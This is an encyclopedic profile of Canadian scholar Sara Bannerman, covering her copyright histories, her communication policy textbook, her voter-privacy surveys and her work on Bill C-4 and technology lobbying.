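# Sara Bannerman: Canadian scholar of copyright, communication policy and AI governance

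## Bannerman's career and the question her research asks

Sara Bannerman is a Canadian scholar of communication policy and a professor in the Department of Communication Studies and Media Arts at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. She studies who makes the rules for communication and culture, and who benefits from them. Her longest-running subject is copyright, which gives authors or other rights holders legal control, for a limited time, over how others copy and use their works. She has also written on privacy, broadcasting, lobbying by technology companies, and political parties' use of personal data.

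She came to AI through these older subjects and is not a technical AI researcher. Someone who follows AI policy might first encounter her work in the dispute over whether developers may copy books and articles to train their models. Her work also comes up in debates about recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what Netflix or YouTube users see, and in research on which companies lobby the Canadian government.

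### Degrees, posts and the research chair

According to her McMaster University faculty profile, *Sara J Bannerman*, she earned a Bachelor of Music at Queen's University (1994–1998), then an MA (2004) and a PhD (2009) in communication studies at Carleton University, and joined McMaster in 2011. She later returned to music with a study of how Canadian musicians use crowdfunding. She was an associate professor in January 2022 and a full professor by July 2025, when she used that rank in signing a notice to colleagues about her textbook *Canadian Communication Policy and Law* (Bannerman, 2025).

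Bannerman received a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, a federally funded university post for researchers earlier in their careers. The federal Canada Research Chairs programme disclosed a start date of 1 May 2016 and an award of $500,000 over five years, so accounts that put the appointment in 2017 are wrong. The chair's original title was International Copyright and Networked Communications Governance. By the time it was renewed, the title had become Communication Policy and Governance, which reflected how far her research had spread beyond copyright.

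Bannerman took up the chair in May 2016, but it is unclear whether she still holds it in December 2026. McMaster University's *Ten McMaster researchers named Canada Research Chairs* (2022), which announced her renewal, says that Tier 2 chairs last five years and that a holder can renew once. If her second term directly followed the first, it ended in spring 2026. If it began with the announcement in January 2022, it has about a month left. Canada Research Chairs listed her as a chairholder in November 2025, without term dates, and she still used the title in *Textbook updates* (Bannerman, 2025), a notice from the end of December 2025. McMaster's profile lists the chair as current. She is not among the ten people in McMaster University's *Ten McMaster researchers named Canada Research Chairs* (2026), but this is little evidence either way, because a Tier 2 holder who has already renewed once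 cannot renew again at that tier.

Bannerman writes often about the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). This United Nations agency hosts talks on new copyright rules and administers the Berne Convention, the 1886 treaty under which member countries protect each other's copyright works to common minimum standards. Neither McMaster's profile nor the International Institute of Communications' *Sara Bannerman (Dr)* mentions a job at WIPO or in the Canadian government. The offices they list are scholarly, such as a seat on the governing board of the International Society for the Theory and History of Intellectual Property. Neither profile covers the two years between her doctorate and McMaster. The Australian National University's research portal lists her 2011 book chapter *We are all Developing Countries*, which would fit a research stay in Canberra, but the entry names no post.

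On her blog, Bannerman watches WIPO from outside, often with impatience. In May 2017 she objected that negotiators had narrowed their list of proposed copyright exceptions and dropped one for data mining in non-profit research. In a 2020 article on WIPO and sustainable development, she concluded that the agency was unlikely to produce an adequate agenda on the subject. In *Middle powers and new copyright coalitions*, Bannerman (2026) took up Prime Minister Mark Carney's call for countries like Canada to form new alliances issue by issue.

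### Rules made by law, by companies and by code

Bannerman uses "governance" more broadly than in everyday speech, to mean anything that sets the terms on which people communicate, including software, technologies and private companies as well as statutes. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig had popularized the idea that code can regulate by the end of the 1990s, with the phrase "code is law". Bannerman applies the idea widely, including to cases that have little to do with the internet's architecture. Her research on cultural funding, for instance, covers government grants, record labels and crowdfunding sites like Kickstarter. Grant juries, label executives and website design all affect which musicians can afford to make a record, but only the juries answer to a public body.

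Libraries are a good place to see the different kinds of rule meet. In a 2016 post Bannerman described the trouble they have with publishers' licence agreements and with technological protection measures, or digital locks, as they try to preserve works and give readers access to them. Suppose a library wants to keep its own copy of an electronic journal in case the publisher closes it. Copyright law may contain an exception that allows the copy. But the library has the journal under a licence, and the licence may forbid what the statute permits. Even if the licence is silent, the file may carry a digital lock, and then the copy command simply fails. Parliament wrote the first of these rules, a company's lawyers wrote the second and a programmer wrote the third. The lock is the most effective of them in practice, since nobody has to notice a breach or go to court. (It also has the state behind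 it. Canadian law has prohibited most breaking of digital locks since 2012, so governance by code is not always an alternative to governance by law.)

If private rules can override public ones like this, it matters how each kind is made. A federal bill in Canada goes through several public stages. A minister or another member introduces it in the House of Commons or the Senate, and members debate its general principle at second reading. It then normally goes to a committee, which calls outside experts and interested groups to testify, accepts written briefs, and reviews the text clause by clause, proposing amendments. At this stage, a professor with survey results or a company with a complaint has the best chance of changing the wording in public view. The full chamber then votes on the result, the other chamber repeats the process, and the bill becomes law with royal assent.

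A streaming company can change its recommendation software without publishing a draft or hearing witnesses, and most of its users will never learn of the change. Yet the change may do more to decide which Canadian films find an audience than an amendment to the Broadcasting Act would. This is the concern behind the Communications Governance Observatory, the research group that Bannerman directs at McMaster. As technologies and private organisations take over more of the regulating, the group asks who governs and how anyone keeps the regulators accountable. In its account, optimists expect the shift away from the state to spread power more widely and make it more democratic, while pessimists expect the new arrangements to be as exploitative as the old ones.

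Bannerman's own work leans towards the pessimists. But if governance is defined so broadly that it includes every design choice, the word no longer distinguishes decisions that shut people out from those that merely annoy them. Users can also leave a service more easily than a country's legal system, and a company that ranks films badly may lose subscribers. Bored Netflix users have alternatives, but a library whose researchers need one particular journal does not, and voters cannot remove their details from a party's database by cancelling a subscription.

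The Observatory's projects have covered the privacy implications of smart cities, political campaigns' use of personal data, platform regulation, algorithmic governance and fake news. The group also sends out a weekly newsletter on communications policy in Canada and abroad. Its listed funders are McMaster, the Canada Research Chairs programme, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (the federal agency that funds research in those fields), the Digital Ecosystems Research Challenge and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The list includes no technology companies, whose lobbying the group studies. In *Sara Bannerman*, her contributor page at the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options, she discloses a research grant from the Privacy Commissioner's office. That office oversees federal privacy law, so it has a stake in her research on where that law should reach, though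 the grant is no reason to doubt her data.

### A textbook that takes sides

Bannerman's third book, *Canadian Communication Policy and Law* (2020), centres on the question of who benefits. It is a 384-page textbook for undergraduates in media and communication, and it followed two histories of international copyright, published in 2013 and 2016. The book opens with a chapter called "Whom Do Law and Policy Serve?", then introduces the Canadian legal system. The next nine chapters cover freedom of expression and censorship, defamation, privacy, government surveillance, intellectual property, telecommunications, broadcasting, the internet, and access to information. The last chapter teaches students how to find and cite legal sources.

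Unlike a plain guide to the rules, the book offers many theories for judging them. Pluralists see policy as the outcome of competition among many groups, none of which wins every time. Libertarians start from individual liberty and want the state to do less. Critical political economists look at who owns the media and who profits, and Marxists do so with a focus on class. Feminist, queer, critical race and critical disability scholars examine how apparently neutral rules affect people whom lawmakers did not have in mind. Postcolonial scholars trace the lasting effects of empire on the law, and intersectional analysis considers people who face several of these disadvantages at once.

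The choice of theory can change how a scholar judges a rule. Fair dealing is the Canadian rule that allows some uses of copyright works without permission, provided the statute lists the purpose and the use is fair. In 2012 Parliament added education to the list, and the Supreme Court ruled on the copying of classroom materials. Many universities concluded that they could put articles and book chapters into course packs without permission or payment. Bannerman laid out these facts in a 2016 blog post, while a lawsuit against York University was challenging the universities' view. Two of the textbook's schools of thought would plausibly judge them differently.

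A critical political economist would look at who gains and who loses money. Large academic publishers hold the rights to much of what students read, and academics on public salaries wrote a good deal of it. When a university stops paying to copy an article, the university and its students keep money that would otherwise have gone to a firm with considerable market power. Small Canadian presses and freelance writers lose income too, which would worry a careful political economist. On the whole, though, the wider exception seems to benefit people with less power at the expense of people with more.

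A postcolonial scholar might begin with what is in the course pack. If it includes a story that an anthropologist recorded in an Indigenous community and later published, the anthropologist or the press owns the copyright in the printed text. The community may regard the story as its own and may have rules about who can tell it and when, but those rules don't count in a copyright dispute. The university once had to ask at least the press for permission, but now it doesn't have to ask anyone, and the story spreads further without the community's consent. The scholar might object that letting the university copy texts for students without the publisher's permission leaves in place the older assumption about who can own a text, and may worsen its effects.

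Both read the statute correctly but disagree about which relationship matters most. The best argument for teaching theory and law together is that a student who had learned only the rule would not see that there was anything to disagree about.

Public praise for the book comes mainly from six endorsements, which Bannerman reproduced in her 2025 notice. Vincent Mosco of Queen's University, a prominent political economist of communication, welcomed its use of critical theory, including work on gender, race and Indigenous peoples. Tamara Shepherd of the University of Calgary singled out its guidance on legal research. Others praised its scope and clear prose, and none of the six included any criticism. The endorsements are good evidence of the book's aims but weak evidence of how well it achieves them, because publishers ask for endorsements from scholars they expect to be sympathetic. One of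 the six endorsers, Dwayne Winseck, was a professor in the Carleton school where Bannerman took her doctorate.

Lisa Taylor, a journalism professor at what was then Ryerson University, contrasted the book with introductions that present their subject neutrally, and praised it for "a vigorous critique of Canada's legal and regulatory communications framework". A critic would object to that same quality, because beginners have no independent knowledge of the framework to weigh the critique against. The opening question, whom the law serves, also tilts the inquiry a little, because it suggests that the law serves some people at others' expense. A libertarian would rather ask whether the state should regulate speech or broadcasting at all.

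The book's critical stance has a decent defence. It covers pluralist and libertarian thought alongside the critical schools, and its chapters on the legal system and on research give students the means to check its claims. Writers who call their textbooks neutral also choose which cases to include and whose complaints to leave out, and they are less likely to say so. On balance, the book still seems worth assigning, though its critical stance is a reason to pair it with something drier. Its age may be a bigger problem in a classroom, because Parliament rewrote much of Canadian broadcasting law in 2023, three years after publication. At the end of 2025, Bannerman was sending colleagues updates to the text.

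## Copyright history from archives and treaty records

Bannerman's two histories of copyright are both about the Berne Convention and who gained from it. *The Struggle for Canadian Copyright* (Bannerman, 2013) draws mainly on government letters, cabinet memoranda and the records of treaty conferences. It runs from 1842 to 1971 and covers much the same ground as her doctoral thesis. In her account, Canada joined the treaty as a British colony, tried to leave within three years and failed. Later governments stayed in largely because membership seemed to mark Canada as a modern, respectable country, even though Canadians paid far more for foreign works than foreigners paid for theirs.

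The treaty initially offered Canada little. It most benefited countries whose books sold abroad, and Canada registered just 574 copyrights in 1886. Canada had no diplomats and sent nobody to the founding meetings. The British government asked whether it would join, Canada's prime minister agreed in six words, and British delegates signed for the whole empire.

Canadian printers were already complaining. In 1885 the novelist William Kirby, lobbying for protection, had warned the prime minister that the publishing trade would become extinct without it. He was exaggerating, since by Bannerman's figures employment in printing and publishing had almost doubled in the decade to 1881, and it grew by another 30% in the next. But the printers did have a real grievance, which concerned the United States.

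### The act of 1889

Until 1891, American law gave foreign authors no copyright. A New York printer could reprint an English novel without asking or paying the author, then sell it in Canada after paying a 12.5% duty. Imperial copyright law stopped a Toronto printer from doing the same. Canada's Parliament first tried to fix this in 1872, as Bannerman recounts in *Copyright*, a book chapter on the history of Canadian reform, with a bill that would have let Canadian printers reprint British books under licence for a 12.5% fee paid to the copyright owner. Britain refused assent because it did not want cheap colonial reprints in circulation and feared they would spoil its chances of a copyright treaty with the United States.

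Parliament tried again in 1889, and as in 1872 the vote was unanimous. To get Canadian copyright under the new act, an owner had to print and publish the work in Canada first, or within a month of its appearance elsewhere. Otherwise, the government could grant a compulsory licence, which let someone else publish the work without the owner's permission. The publisher of a novel that came out in London on 1 March would have had until about 1 April to get the text across the Atlantic, find a printer and bring out a Canadian edition. Few publishers would have done this for a book with uncertain sales, and a Toronto firm could then have applied to print it. Canadian readers would have got a cheaper book and a Canadian printer the printing job, but the author would have lost control of the edition.

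The act conflicted with the Berne Convention, which required a work to satisfy only the formalities of the country it came from. The London novel was therefore entitled to protection in Canada without being printed there. Officials also thought the compulsory licences broke the treaty. The conflict was less clear at the time than it looks now. Bannerman points out in a footnote that member countries still disagreed in 1897 about what the rule on formalities meant, and that it became firm only in 1908. Parliament did not rely on that uncertainty. Along with the act, it asked Britain to withdraw Canada from the treaty.

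Withdrawal was legally simple because the British delegates, when they signed in 1886, had reserved the right to withdraw Canada, India and other named colonies individually. But Britain controlled Canada's foreign relations and could block its legislation. The 1889 act had received royal assent but still needed a proclamation to take effect, and Britain never issued one. In March 1890 the colonial secretary, Lord Knutsford, told Canada's governor general that Canada did not need to leave the treaty, since the conflicting act would not get British approval.

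Britain wanted one copyright law across its empire, and a committee that studied the act warned that other colonies would copy Canada. Officials also feared for the treaty. Bannerman's thesis, *Canada and the Berne Convention, 1886-1971*, notes that Canada would have been the first country to leave. Henry Bergne, one of the British delegates who had signed the treaty, was furious that a colony might wreck it over an "infinitesimal interest in the publishing business". The January 1890 issue of the treaty union's journal, which WIPO has put online, described Canadian opposition growing from vague rumours into a formal campaign whose supporters expected to win.

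The act's main champion was John Thompson, the justice minister, who became prime minister in 1892. He argued that the treaty had been written for Europe, where readers lived close together and many, especially in Britain, borrowed from libraries. Canada had fewer people than London, spread over an area nearly the size of Europe, and there, he said, "he who reads must buy". In November 1894 he went to London to pursue the dispute, and Toronto's *Globe* expected a decisive step. He died of a heart attack at Windsor Castle on 12 December, and a British warship carried his body home.

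No later prime minister gave copyright as much attention. In a 2019 blog post, Bannerman wrote that the death changed the course of Canadian copyright history and possibly of international copyright. The first claim is plausible, but the files don't contain enough evidence to support the second. Nobody disclosed what settlement was on offer, and Britain had been refusing the act for five years. The case for the act had also weakened since 1891, when the United States began to protect foreign authors whose books were typeset there. That removed some of the competition from American reprints made without paying the author, which had led Canadian printers to lobby Parliament.

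Canada then gave up on designing its own copyright law. In 1910 the colonies agreed to adopt British copyright provisions in return for recognition throughout the empire. The Canadian act of 1921, often called the country's first sovereign copyright law, copied the British one almost word for word.

### A rich country that imported its books

In the 1960s, newly independent countries shared Canada's old complaint. Like Canada, they imported most of their books, and they wanted the power to license cheap editions of foreign works. A 1967 conference in Stockholm produced a compromise that satisfied neither side, and some feared that one side or the other would leave the treaty.

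Canadian officials had doubts of their own. The minister for external affairs told colleagues that copyright cost the Canadian public about $8 million, and that as much as 90% of this went on protecting foreign works. (The footnote for this figure in Bannerman's chapter points to a letter from 1928, which cannot be right for a comment on the 1967 conference. The number may well be sound, but a reader who wanted to check it would have to hunt for the document.)

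In 1969 a government committee proposed that Canada count as a developing country for copyright purposes. The United Nations definition covered countries with an average income of $300 a year or less. The committee wanted to base the definition on trade in copyright works instead, so that any country that imported far more than it exported could keep somewhat lower protection. Someone in the government left a note on the file calling this "utter nonsense", because Canada had the third-highest income per head in the world.

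Bannerman considers the proposal radical because a definition based on trade could have produced unexpected alliances in other fields as well. The note still had a point, since a country that can easily afford foreign textbooks is not in the same position as one whose schools go without them, even if both have an import imbalance.

Officials then tried to organise a bloc of "intermediate" countries, which imported more copyright works than they exported but were too rich to count as developing. They hoped the bloc would hold the balance of power and win a treaty that let countries choose levels of protection to suit their circumstances. The effort collapsed because too few countries were interested and the Canadian government worried about its relations with the United States, Britain and France.

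At the 1971 conference that resolved the crisis, the Canadian delegation announced, "We are all developing countries". Canada then declined to sign the revised treaty and did not join it until 1998. In the meantime it settled into Group B, the bloc of industrialised countries at WIPO. In *Canadian Copyright* (2011), Bannerman argued that Canada's history shows it could support progressive change, but that it has not lived up to certain ideals of what a middle power does. A middle power is a state with some influence in world affairs but less than a great power, and Canadians have often liked to think of their country as an honest broker.

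### How scientific articles came under copyright

*International Copyright and Access to Knowledge* (Bannerman, 2016) covers far more of the world. Access to knowledge is the principle that intellectual property rules should leave people able to read, learn from and build on existing works. The book traces this principle through the treaty's history, with chapters on scientific works, education, news and translation. It then looks at the developing countries, Indigenous peoples and non-governmental organisations that had a stake in the outcome.

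An 1884 draft of the treaty allowed people in member countries to reprint articles from each other's newspapers and periodicals, but made exceptions for some kinds, including scientific articles. A conference in 1885 removed these exceptions, after which anyone could reprint or translate a scientific article unless its author or publisher had expressly forbidden it. Bannerman gives much of the credit to Louis-Joseph Janvier, a Haitian diplomat and writer who pressed for broad access to scientific work. He also had a professional interest in it. The treaty text in *Le Droit d'Auteur*, the union's journal, lists him among the signatories as a doctor of medicine from the Paris faculty.

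The default lasted about two decades. The 1908 revision of the treaty required the author's consent before anyone in another member country reproduced a scientific work from a periodical. Negotiators returned to the subject in 1948, 1952 and 1967, but scientific articles never regained their old status. Bannerman explains the treaty's history partly by path dependency, in which early choices become hard to reverse. Imperial powers signed for their colonies, as Britain did for Canada, so many of the countries that later complained about the system had no say in founding it.

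In March 2016 Bannerman connected this history to Sci-Hub, the website that gives away pirated research papers. Its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, had been a student in Kazakhstan when she was asked to pay about $32 a paper. Bannerman wrote that Elbakyan's efforts reflected a sentiment as old as the treaty system, from before copyright "took a wrong turn". The history is sound, and it shows that the idea of circulating research freely predates internet activism. But the old rule mostly helped readers of journals whose owners didn't care about copying, and it would do little for a student in Elbakyan's position today. The 1886 treaty let a periodical forbid all copying with one general notice at the front of each issue, and a large commercial publisher would print that notice every time.

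Bannerman's pessimism about WIPO in her 2020 article on sustainable development also rests on history. She reviewed older criticisms of the idea of sustainability and WIPO's past attempts at a development policy, and argued that an adequate agenda would have to come from outside the agency. She has good reason for doubt. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil led a push to change WIPO's priorities, but the development agenda that members eventually approved did not include the access-to-knowledge treaty some developing countries had wanted. The best evidence against her view is the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, in which WIPO members made it easier to produce and share books in formats that blind people can use. It took effect in 2016, after Canada became the twentieth country to join. But the treaty covers a narrow need that few governments wanted to be seen opposing, so it is a weak guide to what WIPO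 could do about educational or scientific works in general.

### What the abandoned rules can prove

Archival work of this kind is well suited to showing that people proposed other rules, why they did so and who stopped them. Knutsford's letter, for example, is strong evidence that Canada did not stay in the treaty by choice. But archives cannot show that the other rules would have worked better. In her 2019 post, Bannerman wrote that the treaty's survival held back Canadian publishing and kept British, French and German publishers dominant for more than a century. Archival records cannot settle that claim because it depends on what would have happened if the 1889 act had taken effect.

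The United States is the closest test case. It stayed out of the Berne Convention until 1989, required domestic printing for much of that time, and built an enormous publishing industry. But it had more than ten times Canada's population, so London publishers who would follow a printing rule to reach American readers might have ignored Canada rather than follow the same rule there.

The historian Eli MacLaren's *Dominion and Agency* supports part of Bannerman's case. MacLaren also blames copyright law for stunting Canadian publishing between 1867 and 1918, but he describes a different mechanism. First publication in Canada did not secure copyright in the big British and American markets, so Canadian authors took their books to foreign publishers. MacLaren adds that a lack of copyright helped some authors succeed.

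In 1931 Canada required copyright collectives, which sell licences on behalf of many owners, to register lists of the works they claimed. This looked like the kind of formality the treaty prohibited, but no country ever brought a major challenge. Bannerman cited the example in January 2016, when the Canadian government was considering a registration requirement for the last twenty years of a longer copyright term. The precedent shows that Canada had once tested the treaty's limits without penalty, but it doesn't settle whether the 2016 plan was legal.

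Reviews of the first book appeared in *Papers of the Bibliographical Society of Canada* in 2014 and the *Canadian Journal of Communication* in 2015. Zachary Mercado (2017) reviewed the second for the *Northern Ireland Legal Quarterly*. The first book was also used in a legal argument about the purpose of Canadian copyright.

In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a user's right, which courts must not read narrowly. In 2012 it applied that view to song previews and to teachers who copied short excerpts for their classes. By Bannerman's account, the law professor Ysolde Gendreau objected that the Court had invented a purpose for the Copyright Act, which did not state one. Canada also had no founding story like that of the French authors' rights movement, so Gendreau argued that putting users on a similar level to authors had "no textual foundation". By contrast, Myra Tawfik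 argued in *The Supreme Court of Canada and the "Fair Dealing Trilogy"* (2013) that the Court understood "Canada's own particular copyright story" and no longer needed to lean on British or American precedents. In an April 2015 post Bannerman sided with Tawfik, arguing that Canadians had worried about the price and availability of books since the nineteenth century.

Bannerman's research documents that worry, but it also offers Gendreau some support. The loudest supporters of the 1889 act were printers and publishers who wanted business, and the act never came into force. The statute that judges interpret today, including its fair dealing provisions, descends from the one Canada copied from Britain in 1921. Tawfik herself traces the wording to Britain and says that outside pressure too often shaped Canadian copyright law.

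The history therefore shows what many Canadians wanted from copyright, which differs from what Parliament enacted. Tawfik's better argument is that Parliament could have overruled the 2004 decision when it amended the act in 2012, but it left the decision alone and added new purposes to fair dealing, including parody and satire. That counts in favour of users' rights regardless of anything Thompson did. Tawfik has since written a full history, *For the Encouragement of Learning* (2023), which Katarina Daniels reviewed for the *Canadian Law Library Review*.

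### Middle powers try again

The failed coalition of 1969 became relevant again in January 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney called for new alliances at the World Economic Forum. In a post two weeks later, Bannerman asked whether Canada would try this at WIPO, perhaps by joining groups it had stayed out of from loyalty to Group B. She suggested that new coalitions might strengthen work on copyright exceptions for libraries and schools, the protection of Indigenous knowledge, or "provisions on AI". She did not say what those provisions should contain, though in 2017 she had regretted the loss of a proposed exception for data mining.

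Bannerman is cautious because her research on the earlier attempt taught her that a coalition takes planning, relationships and years of institutional support. She also warned that middle powers have often served as satellites of the United States. AI may make common ground harder to find than it was in 1969. A country that imports most of its books might want its researchers to be free to mine foreign works, while its own authors want foreign AI companies to pay for theirs. Canada also still sells most of its exports to the United States, so the fear of offending Washington, which contributed to the first coalition's failure, remains.

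## Surveys and lobbying records on political parties and technology companies

Bannerman studies datafied campaigning, in which political parties use personal data to profile voters, target them and test messages on them. Parties do not open their voter databases to researchers, and no federal regulator audits them, so she has studied the practice mainly by surveying voters. For her copyright histories, by contrast, she could read ministers' letters to one another.

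According to *Privacy and Canadian Political Parties* (Bannerman, Kalinina et al., 2022), a party's database starts with names and addresses from Elections Canada. Canvassers add what they learn on the doorstep, and parties increasingly add data from social media and commercial brokers. In 2019 British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that canvassers for the province's parties were also recording their own observations about whoever answered the door. He doubted that most people would agree to this if they knew.

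### What voters know and what they would allow

In August 2020 Bannerman and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Canadians through an online panel. They asked whether respondents believed federal parties collected each of 14 kinds of personal information for campaigning. More than 60% said yes for names, addresses, phone numbers, age and gender. About half knew parties might record whether they had voted, and only 21% thought parties collected information about their online activities. The researchers also asked whether parties should be allowed to hold each kind freely, only with explicit consent, or never.

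| Information | Believed parties collect it | Said parties should never collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | over 60% | 17% |
| Political views | 30% | 46% |
| Ethnicity | 27% | 48% |
| Income | 23% | 65% |
| Occupation | 20% | 50% |
| Social media identity | 19% | 67% |
| Religion | 17% | 55% |

The sample matched the population on age, gender and province, but it was not random and had too few older adults, so the percentages are approximate. Calling the middle column "awareness" is also a problem, because nobody outside the parties knows exactly what each one holds. A respondent who said that no party had recorded her religion may have been right.

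The last column shows the usual weakness of stated preferences, because the question did not make people weigh privacy against what a campaign needs. About one respondent in six would forbid parties to hold voters' names, although election law gives parties those names and campaigns have long depended on them. Bannerman later summarised these answers by saying that many Canadians would not consent to the range of data parties collect. That is a fair guess about the people who answered "never", but those who wanted a consent rule might well agree if a party they liked asked them.

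The researchers also tested whether learning about the databases discourages political engagement. They asked how likely respondents were to talk to campaign staff, in person or by phone, and to interact with parties on social media. Later in the survey, they told everyone that parties might collect information such as religion, ethnicity and political views, and asked again. For social media, 77 people went from likely to unlikely and 33 moved the other way, which reduced the number willing to engage from 308 to 264 out of 948. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For conversations in person or by phone, 54 people became less willing and 73 more willing, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

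Every respondent got the warning, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer the warning seemed to invite. People who already believed that parties collected many kinds of data were no less willing to engage, and after the warning they were very slightly more willing to do so on social media, which fits the theory poorly. They did report more concern, but prior awareness, views on democracy and demographics together explained only 9% of the variation in concern. Bannerman and colleagues called the study exploratory and proposed an experiment in which only one group would learn what parties collect.

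A larger poll of 2,001 adults followed in April 2026, reported in Ipsos' *Canadians Want Stronger Protections in How Federal Political Parties Collect and Use Personal Information* (2026). Four advocacy groups commissioned the questions, with input from Bannerman. A third of respondents trusted federal parties to protect their personal information, about the same as for large private companies and well below the 51% for federal departments. About 70% did not know that parties are exempt from the privacy laws that apply to businesses and public bodies. 80% agreed that parties should follow the same rules, and 10% disagreed.

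The wording of the questions explains part of that majority, because some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Ipsos also presented the opposite statement, that because of their role in democracy, parties should be able to use voters' information without privacy law applying, and 27% agreed. Since 80% and 27% add up to 107%, at least 7% of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

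A question that made respondents choose among four arrangements is better evidence. In response, 68% picked one of the two that involved legal requirements, 10% picked one of the two that left parties to enforce their own policies, and the rest had no opinion. In 2020, after hearing that federal privacy law generally did not apply to parties, 85% of Bannerman's respondents said it should and 4% said it should not. The two samples were taken almost six years apart, and few respondents in either supported self-regulation.

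Neither survey can show how much people care. The poll's sponsors launched a petition alongside it (OpenMedia, *New poll*). By late 2026 it had just over 18,400 signatures, about half of them on paper, according to the campaign page (OpenMedia, *Our Data Isn't Political Currency*, 2026). That is respectable for a petition on privacy law, but tiny compared with 80% of Canadian adults. Elections will not reveal much either, because the three main parties Bannerman studied took the same side.

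### Bill C-4

Federal privacy law covers government departments and businesses, but not political parties. The Canada Elections Act required federal parties to publish privacy policies, but it set no minimum standard for what the policies promised. British Columbia's privacy law gives people a right to see and correct the information that organisations hold about them. In 2019, three residents tried to exercise these rights with the Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats. The parties replied that a provincial law could not bind them.

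In Canada, a federal law overrides a provincial one if nobody can obey both, or if the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. The B.C. Supreme Court (2024) found neither kind of conflict, so the provincial law applied. All three parties appealed in June 2024 (Court of Appeal for British Columbia, *Notice of Appeal*, 2024).

A year later the Liberal government introduced Bill C-4, which dealt mostly with the cost of living. Part 4 exempted federal parties from provincial and territorial privacy law, retroactively to 31 May 2000. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that the government wanted to make the British Columbia case moot. Part 4 did require parties to appoint a privacy officer and obey their own privacy policies, with a maximum fine of $5,000 for an organisation that did not. In *C-4, privacy erasure bill, passes through committee with no debate*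 (2025), Bannerman complained that the House finance committee had not debated Part 4, although seven of the twelve briefs it published dealt with it.

Bannerman then submitted a brief to the Senate, *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* (Bannerman, 2025), dated 11 December 2025, the day the House passed the bill. She made four objections, and her survey bears directly on only one of them, that parties collect personal data in secret.

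Bannerman was also concerned about sovereignty. Canadian parties rely on American platforms and data companies, which she thought unwise while President Trump was threatening Canada. A consent rule would help only indirectly, since a voter can consent to a party that sends the data to an American contractor. She also warned that the data could be used to do harm, and asked what would happen if a governing party's files reached the state, border officials or a foreign government. Those cases were hypothetical, but she had also warned about breaches, and in 2026 a political party leaked the personal information of nearly 3 million Albertans, according to OpenMedia.

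Her most philosophical objection was that datafied campaigning damages democratic deliberation, and her main example was A/B testing. A party might show one version of a donation ad to 10,000 people and a version with a different headline to another 10,000. If 200 people click on the first and 260 on the second, the party keeps the second headline. It then tests two pictures under that headline, then two colours for the button, perhaps through hundreds of rounds. It can also run the tests separately for young renters and retired homeowners, and finish with two ads that have little in common, without having to ask what either group thinks about housing.

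Bannerman compared this with university research, where people must agree to take part in an experiment. The comparison is uncomfortable for the parties, but by the same standard a charity would need consent to test two fundraising letters. Clicks are also not votes, and her brief does not measure how far such ads change people's minds. Privacy law would not restrict much of the practice either, because a party can show two ads to random strangers without knowing anything about them. It needs personal data to sort people into groups and decide whose doors to skip, which may be the more serious harm.

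She recommended deleting Part 4 and putting parties under the federal privacy law for businesses. If senators would not go that far, she recommended that they remove parties' exemption from provincial law, keep the new duties, and make parties' policies follow the ten fair information principles behind Canada's existing privacy laws. The principles include stating a purpose for collecting data, getting consent, and letting people see and correct their records. She also backed the federal privacy commissioner's request that parties report breaches within seven days.

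Bannerman's brief relies too heavily on her survey when it claims that privacy protection promotes engagement with democracy, especially online. The survey measured how people responded to hearing about data collection, but it did not test whether stronger protection would lead them to re-engage.

Lawyers for the parties argued the opposing case in February 2026, at the hearings where Bannerman also testified. They said that volunteers do much of a party's work and could not be expected to follow as many as 14 overlapping privacy laws. They also argued that voters should have the same rights wherever they live, and that a province that regulates how federal parties talk to voters is in effect regulating federal elections. The Liberals' lawyer also feared that a campaign might tie up a rival's staff by flooding them with requests for personal files.

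These are decent arguments for a single federal regime, but much weaker ones for the regime in Part 4, under which each party writes its own rules. The commissioner who enforces the elections act told senators that her office would have to master 15 different policies. Provincial parties in British Columbia already campaign under a real privacy law, so it is hard to believe that volunteers could not cope with one. The Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (2026) accepts the case for uniformity, but a majority of the committee's members judged the existing rules gravely inadequate.

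Bannerman told the same committee that data companies use AI and statistical inference to work out people's political views and economic circumstances. She also pointed out that privacy law depends on individual consent, while data about one person can now be used to infer things about another. This weakens Bannerman's own remedy, because a voter who refuses to tell a canvasser anything may still have her party preference predicted from her neighbours' answers.

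The Senate voted down a motion to delete Part 4, but added a clause that would have ended the exemption after three years. On 12 March 2026 the House rejected the clause, arguing in part that senators traditionally defer to MPs on election law. The Senate accepted this, and the bill became law the same day. In *Canada's three main federal political parties are working together to fight voter privacy rights* (2026), also published that day, Bannerman predicted that the act would end the British Columbia case, where the appeal had been on hold since the government introduced the bill. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal since, so the 2024 judgment still stands, but it interprets a provincial law that Parliament says federal parties never had to obey.

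The government had promised more privacy rules in a later bill, and it proposed some in Bill C-25, which would also raise the maximum fine for an organisation to $100,000. According to CBA National's *Protecting Canadians' political data*, the Canadian Bar Association found protections still missing, including a right to see one's own file and openness about the use of AI to profile voters. News coverage concentrated on the bill's proposed ban on deepfakes of political figures. Nichols (2026), in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*, noted its exemptions for parody and satire.

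### Who lobbies on copyright

The parties had no need to lobby for Part 4, since their own MPs voted on it. Technology companies have to lobby for what they want, and when they pay people to do so, the federal lobbying registry generally records who the lobbyists are, what subjects they raise and which officials they contact. Bannerman has used the registry to study copyright in *The copyright tech lobby*, a project she presented as work in progress (Bannerman).

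Her team began with registrations that listed intellectual property as a subject, then removed those that concerned only patents, trademarks or other matters outside copyright. They coded each remaining organisation as an owner, a user, a mix of the two, or an intermediary, which carries other people's works. Owners, such as publishers, want stronger rights, and users, such as libraries or students, want more freedom to copy. The team also recorded the country from which each organisation was controlled, so that an American firm's Canadian office would count as American. The "copyright tech lobby" of the title consisted of six companies that mainly run online platforms and had registered to lobby on intellectual property: Amazon, Google, eBay, TikTok, Twitter and D2L, a Canadian company that makes software for schools.

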